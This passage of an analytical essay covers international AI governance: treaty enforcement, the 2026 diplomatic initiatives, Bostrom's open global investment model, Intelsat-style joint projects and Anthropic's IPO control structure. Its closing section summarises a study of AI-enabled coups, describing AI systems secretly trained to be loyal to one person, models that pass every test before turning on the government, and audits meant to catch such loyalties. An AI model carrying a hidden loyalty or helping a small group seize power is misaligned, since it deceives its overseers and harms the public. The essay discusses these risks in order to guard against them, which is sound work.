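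The authors answer that no other industry would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. The disagreement is mostly about whether the risk is that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of responding AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably accept it for the medicines that better models might lead to. The authors concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer in case safety research turns out to be hard.

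**Enforcement against a great power** is the draft's weakest point. The authors cite as precedents the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The authors expect that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use limited force, and they note that gathering chips at known sites would make the chips easier to disable. But a state that wanted to cripple its rival's economy could find the sites just as easily, so the two governments would have to trust each other a good deal before they registered anything.

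A country that left the agreement would still face its limits, because members may take protective actions against non-members too and would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. But the country would keep the chips and factories on its own soil. To lengthen the time it would then need to build superintelligence, the Council could cap annual chip production and would have to approve every sale of chip-making machines.

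The power the draft treaty gives the United States and China will trouble other countries. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. The paper argues that no agreement can work without both countries, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly. The Council could admit other members, such as countries with particular influence over chip production. Countries that joined the treaty would also gain access to chips that outsiders could not buy. These arguments justify giving Washington and Beijing a veto over the limits themselves, but not over each French training run.

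Taiwan would need a special arrangement because China does not accept it as a state. The authors suggest modeling it on the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan does not count as a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but international inspectors visit the sites under an agreement with the United States.

Critics may also fear that governments would use the monitoring of researchers and computers for political repression. The authors accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

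### What governments agreed or proposed in 2026

None of the main diplomatic initiatives of 2026 came close to the draft's limits.

| Initiative | Binding limit on AI | Procedure for settling disputes |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue (September to November) | None | None, only a channel for warnings |
| Paris Call (9 November) | None | None |
| Guterres's call (23 November) | None, only a request for a global framework | None |
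| Manchester Compact (proposed 30 November) | None in the proposal | None in the proposal |

The Paris Call came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

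The signatories promised to develop common ways of testing models and to publish non-sensitive results. Developers agreed to build in ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company a lot of room to decide. The signatories promised to share information, report serious incidents and build early warning systems, but they set no deadline for reports and left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

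Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy of the call list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. No version gives anyone the right to inspect a signatory.

In a speech on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent overseers could eventually judge whether a country had kept its promises, but governments would first have to agree on what to promise and what the overseers could see.

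A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact, under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain had signaled interest in using the G20 for AI standards by the time of the Paris meeting. The G20's advantage is that it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot punish anyone, so a compact would need another body to deal with violations.

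### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have been talking directly. Their officials discussed AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. During the visit, the two countries set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese announcement called it simply an AI dialogue.

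They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

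Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the closest the talks have come to a limit, but "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone switched the system on. Neither country can easily check what the other's weapons do without a human. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise, because a weaker state that was losing ground might want to automate its response. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for launching nuclear weapons.

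Frequent meetings at least give the two leaders chances to settle details. They met three times between May and November, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported that they planned a fourth meeting in Miami. Scher and colleagues expect countries to reach a full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The warning channel fits that first stage.

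To make the channel useful in a dispute, the two governments would have to define what counts as an incident, name the officials who answer and set a deadline for replies. The draft's deadlines of 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain would be a reasonable start. The governments could also exchange lists of their largest data centers before agreeing to any limit, while both still had little to lose. Each side could then check whether the other reports honestly by comparing the other's list with its own satellite images.

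## Proposals to share ownership of the first AGI

Some researchers think a rival state should have a share in a frontier system, which neither the draft treaty nor the diplomacy of 2026 would give it. The Chinese government might fear an American AGI less if China owned a fifth of the company that built it, or if both governments had votes in a joint laboratory. But a share is worth little if whoever holds the computers can ignore it.

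### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants AGI to be developed by companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that the host government set the safety rules and promise not to confiscate the companies. He later called the model "basically the status quo". He sees this as an advantage because courts already protect shareholders, while governments would need years to negotiate a new international body.

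The model allows for several competing companies or only one. In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single "AGI Corp" is based in the United States and sells shares on a stock exchange. The US government helps it stay ahead by subsidizing it, limiting its competitors' access to chips and waiving antitrust law so that it can buy those competitors. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, may also invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity hold a significant part of the stock.

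A company can separate votes from profits. Bostrom imagines shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. He offers these numbers as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. But if one person held 0.1% of the stock in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, that person would have just over half the votes. A company could therefore sell nearly all its future profits to the world without giving up control.

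The host government would keep a great deal of power without owning any of the company. It could ban a product, halt development until the company met a safety standard, and vet the staff for spies. Bostrom compares this with the defense industry, where the Pentagon owns no part of Lockheed Martin but is its main customer, regulates it closely and places officials in its factories.

### Whether worldwide shareholding is fairer

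Bostrom argues that selling shares worldwide would spread the gains more equally than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared the project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that global stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, and taxes on the profits would spread the money further.

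The comparison is more accurate for money than for influence. In a national project under democratic control, American voters would, in principle, have equal influence. Shareholders' influence would depend on their wealth and on which class of share they were allowed to buy, so 0.92 could greatly understate its concentration.

Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little say. But he argues that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for them, and that most realistic alternatives would give them even less say. At the price of Anthropic's stock offering in November, however, 1% of that company cost about $14 billion, more than many poor countries' governments spend in a year. An international fund could buy the shares instead, though rich countries would have to pay for it.

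### What a foreign stake is worth if the host may seize it

Owning a stake in a rival's company could make war less likely. In the earlier example of two states, A offers B all of today's benefit, and B attacks if it thinks there is more than about a 28% chance that A's new system will be decisive. A decisive system would give A the entire future, worth 400. Suppose the future consists of AGI Corp's profits and B holds 20% of the shares. B would then get 80 instead of nothing if the system proved decisive, so it would attack only if it put the chance above 50%.

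That calculation assumes B trusts A to keep paying. If B sees a one-in-four chance that A will confiscate its shares, the threshold falls to about 42%. If B is sure of confiscation, the threshold returns to 28%, the same as without shares. If B is certain that the system will be decisive, then even with complete trust in A, B needs 32.5% of the company, which is more than Bostrom's suggested limit.

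Bostrom recognizes that the host state would be tempted to seize a successful AGI company. He suggests laws and treaties against expropriation, regular public pledges, and the legal devices that oil and mining companies use in unstable countries. These would make a seizure politically harder, but the state could repeal its own laws.

He also hopes that rich and powerful Americans would defend the company because they owned part of it. This would probably deter the government from seizing the company without paying for it. But if the government bought out every shareholder at a generous price, those Americans would be richer and might support the buyout. Foreign governments would then have money but no say over the most powerful system in the world, even though they had bought shares to get one.

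The company could give foreign owners a stronger safeguard than a promise by putting some of its data centers abroad, where the host countries could seize them if the United States broke its word. The American atomic plan of 1946 proposed spreading its plants among countries for the same reason.

Bostrom also describes a shared lock. Each partner country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to cause a shutdown, so no single country could sabotage the project.

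But American engineers would have physical access to the lock and could try to remove it, or copy the weights to chips without one. To prevent such copying, manufacturers would have to build the lock into nearly every chip capable of running the model. The partners would also have to notice a seizure early enough for stopping the data centers to make a difference.

### Joint projects modeled on CERN and Intelsat

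Governments could instead build AGI together. The usual models for this are CERN and Intelsat. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built and runs the Large Hadron Collider. Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of governments that built a worldwide network of communications satellites.

| Model | Who votes | Who gains financially | Who holds the machines | Main drawback Bostrom sees |
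|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | That government | Its own agencies | Excludes 95.8% of humanity |
| CERN-like laboratory | Member governments | Whoever the members agree on | The laboratory | Espionage, cost to taxpayers and slowness |
| Intelsat-like consortium | Member governments, largely by investment | Members, by investment | The consortium and its contractors | Slow to negotiate and expensive for governments |
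| Open global investment | Shareholders, by class of share | Shareholders, after tax | The company, under the host's laws | Little influence for poor countries |

At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing council, and richer members pay more. This gives small countries a voice, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is unlikely to accept the same vote as Portugal. CERN is also a poor model for custody of the weights, because its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, while an AGI laboratory would have to keep the weights secret. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with international staff could keep spies out, but he grants that such a project would be fairer than a national one and easier for other great powers to accept.

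Intelsat tied votes mainly to how much each member invested and how much it used the satellites. The American member, the company Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes but needed partners holding at least another 12.5% to make important decisions. Other countries gained influence as their use grew. Members also received a return on their money, which made joining easier to justify at home.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought, takes Intelsat as its preferred model and includes draft treaty text. It argues that most of the benefit of a joint project would come from having a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. It also recommends that the founders leave major decisions for later where possible.

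Intelsat never had a lasting monopoly. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival system, Intersputnik, and several countries launched satellites of their own. Bostrom points out that a joint AGI project would have the same problem unless its members also banned companies and other governments from competing with it. Such a ban would need something like the inspections in the draft treaty. A rival AGI project could defeat the main purpose of the joint one, whereas rival satellites caused little harm.

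Bostrom's model differs from Intelsat's original form mainly in having private investors. They would spare governments much of the expense, and a company could start work before anyone signed a treaty. But foreign governments would lose the standing a treaty gives them, and much of the tax would go to the host country. Intelsat was later privatized, and its shares traded on the stock market from 2013 to 2020.

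### When 40% of the votes amounts to a veto

A member's power depends as much on the required majority as on its share of the votes. Suppose four members run a joint project, and A has 40% of the votes, B 25%, C 20% and D 15%.

| Votes required | Can B, C and D act without A? | Whom A needs to win a vote | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Yes, with 60% | Any one other member | Nobody |
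| At least two-thirds | No | Any two other members | A |
| At least 80% | No | B, and either C or D | A and B |

A has a veto whenever a decision requires more than 60% of the vote, because the other three members together hold only 60%. In general, a member can block a decision if the required majority is greater than the combined share of the other members. A has no veto under a simple majority, but its position is still strong because the others can outvote it only if all three agree.

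Intelsat's permanent rules, in force from 1973, barred any governor on its board from casting more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. A governor with 40% could therefore usually block an important decision, but not if nearly all the other governors supported it.

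The rules must also settle what happens when members cannot agree. Suppose A holds 40% of the votes and wants to train a more dangerous model, but B, C and D object. A cannot go ahead if starting a training run takes a two-thirds vote, but its 40% is enough to keep a run going if stopping one takes two-thirds. A treaty that required two-thirds for both would protect whatever the project was already doing. For a system that could cause a disaster, it would make more sense to require a large majority to go ahead and let a minority order a short pause.

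One objection to any joint project is that pauses and votes take time. Bostrom compares fast AI development with a military campaign, in which commanders must use their own judgment because nobody can write rules quickly enough. Members could let a director act first and review the decision later, as the draft treaty does with its 30-day emergency limits. But the more they delegate, the more the outcome depends on who the director is and whether anyone can remove that person in time.

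### What Anthropic's new shareholders control

Anthropic's stock offering moved the company closer to Bostrom's model. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The buyers became part-owners of a frontier developer but got almost no control over it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the offering, sets out five classes of stock.

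| Class | Holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote a share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
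| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust picks four of the seven directors, and the general vote fills the other three seats. Someone who bought every Class A share would still lose that vote if the founders' company voted the other way. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect any election "regardless of how they vote". According to figures in the same report, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the stock.

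According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the founders' share. If they cannot form a majority, the share is voted the way the Class A holders voted. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. They therefore have less formal power as shareholders than a small investor who can vote. But both companies supply Anthropic with computing power, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not. In a crisis, a supplier that can withhold computing power may have more influence than a shareholder with a tenth of the votes.

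The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most original part of Anthropic's governance structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this was not enough, because this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later a majority.

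The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI failed partly because no independent party had to approve its removal. Anthropic's trustees come closer to being such a party, since they have a stated duty to the public and own no shares in the company. But the agreement that governs the trust is not public, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). So outsiders cannot tell who may change the agreement or dissolve the trust.

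If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not stop the release themselves. The prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, a point that *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes against the idea that trustees control Claude. They could replace the four directors they elect with people who would vote to stop the release, but the release might not come before the board. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for that in the prospectus. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

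An empty seat can also weaken the trust. In early October, according to loops, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote, even though the trust was supposed to hold the majority.

Anthropic's staff may be a further check on the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees have a formal vote in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff settled in 2023 by threatening to resign. A vote could make such a dispute more orderly, but it would also let people whose savings are in the company's stock help decide whether a costly safety measure goes ahead.

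At the time of the offering, Anthropic's seven founders and the trust's four trustees had chosen, or could choose, the whole board. Their independence from investors helps because a board that answered to the stock market would find it harder to delay a profitable model. But the structure gives a foreign government little reassurance. The government could buy stock to share in Anthropic's profits, and under Delaware law a holder with at least $2 million of stock can generally sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Such a suit would be hard to win because directors have wide discretion in balancing their duties. Bostrom's model would need shares with real voting power to give foreign owners a say.

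### How an insider could seize a shared system

Votes and shares work only as long as the people running the system obey the owners. In the 2025 study *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed help from others. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can stop working, but AI systems that replace them might obey whoever gives the orders.

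The study describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. The head of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal, so that military robots pass every test and later turn on the government. Or a few people could keep the best system to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

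All of these could happen in a jointly owned project. A partner with 15% of the votes may have the engineers who maintain the training code, while a partner with 40% may receive only monthly reports. AGI Corp's shareholders would know even less. Bostrom thinks his model would reduce the danger because the company and the government would each have enough power to resist the other. That works only if they do not join forces and neither can use the system in secret.

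Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to adopt and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power. A project could train its model to refuse requests that break these rules, and keep records of what senior staff ask the model to do. But insiders who can get the weights can retrain the model to comply. A joint project would therefore need to require several people from different member countries to approve any access to the weights, and to store the weights on machines that prevent any one person from copying them alone.

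The study also recommends audits for secret loyalties. The government's lawyers raised a similar danger in the dispute over Claude. Auditors who saw only the finished model might easily miss a loyalty that appeared under one rare condition. They would have a better chance if they could inspect the training data and watch the training. The audits would have to start early, because a disloyal system that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on.

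Sharing access would make it harder for one group to gain an exclusive advantage. If the legislature, the courts and every member government could use the same system as the project's director, they could check the director's claims and prepare defenses. But each additional user is another person who might steal the system, and some of its abilities would be too dangerous to share widely. A project could give more people the tools for oversight and cyber defense while limiting access to weapons design.

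Finally, Davidson and colleagues want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one AI system with a hidden loyalty could not control an entire army. This advice conflicts with Forethought's preference for a monopoly and with Bostrom's single AGI Corp, because a country with only one supplier has no alternative.

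A monopoly would also be an unusually valuable target. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from following. Whoever controlled the project then would decide whether to give power back. Forethought acknowledges that this scenario is speculative.

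Dividing the work among several projects would lower the stakes of each capture but make a capture more likely. If each project had a 3% chance of being captured, the chance of losing at least one of five would be about 14%. Whoever captured one would still face four others with similar systems, unless the captured project was far ahead. But the five would also be tempted to cut their precautions to win, while a single project with no close rival could wait without being overtaken. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better.

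A joint project could combine some of the advantages by hiring two or three companies to build separate systems under common safety limits, much as Intelsat hired private firms. Each company's staff could inspect the others' models for hidden loyalties, and no director would depend on a single system. However, the members would pay for the same work more than once and would have to keep the companies from racing one another.
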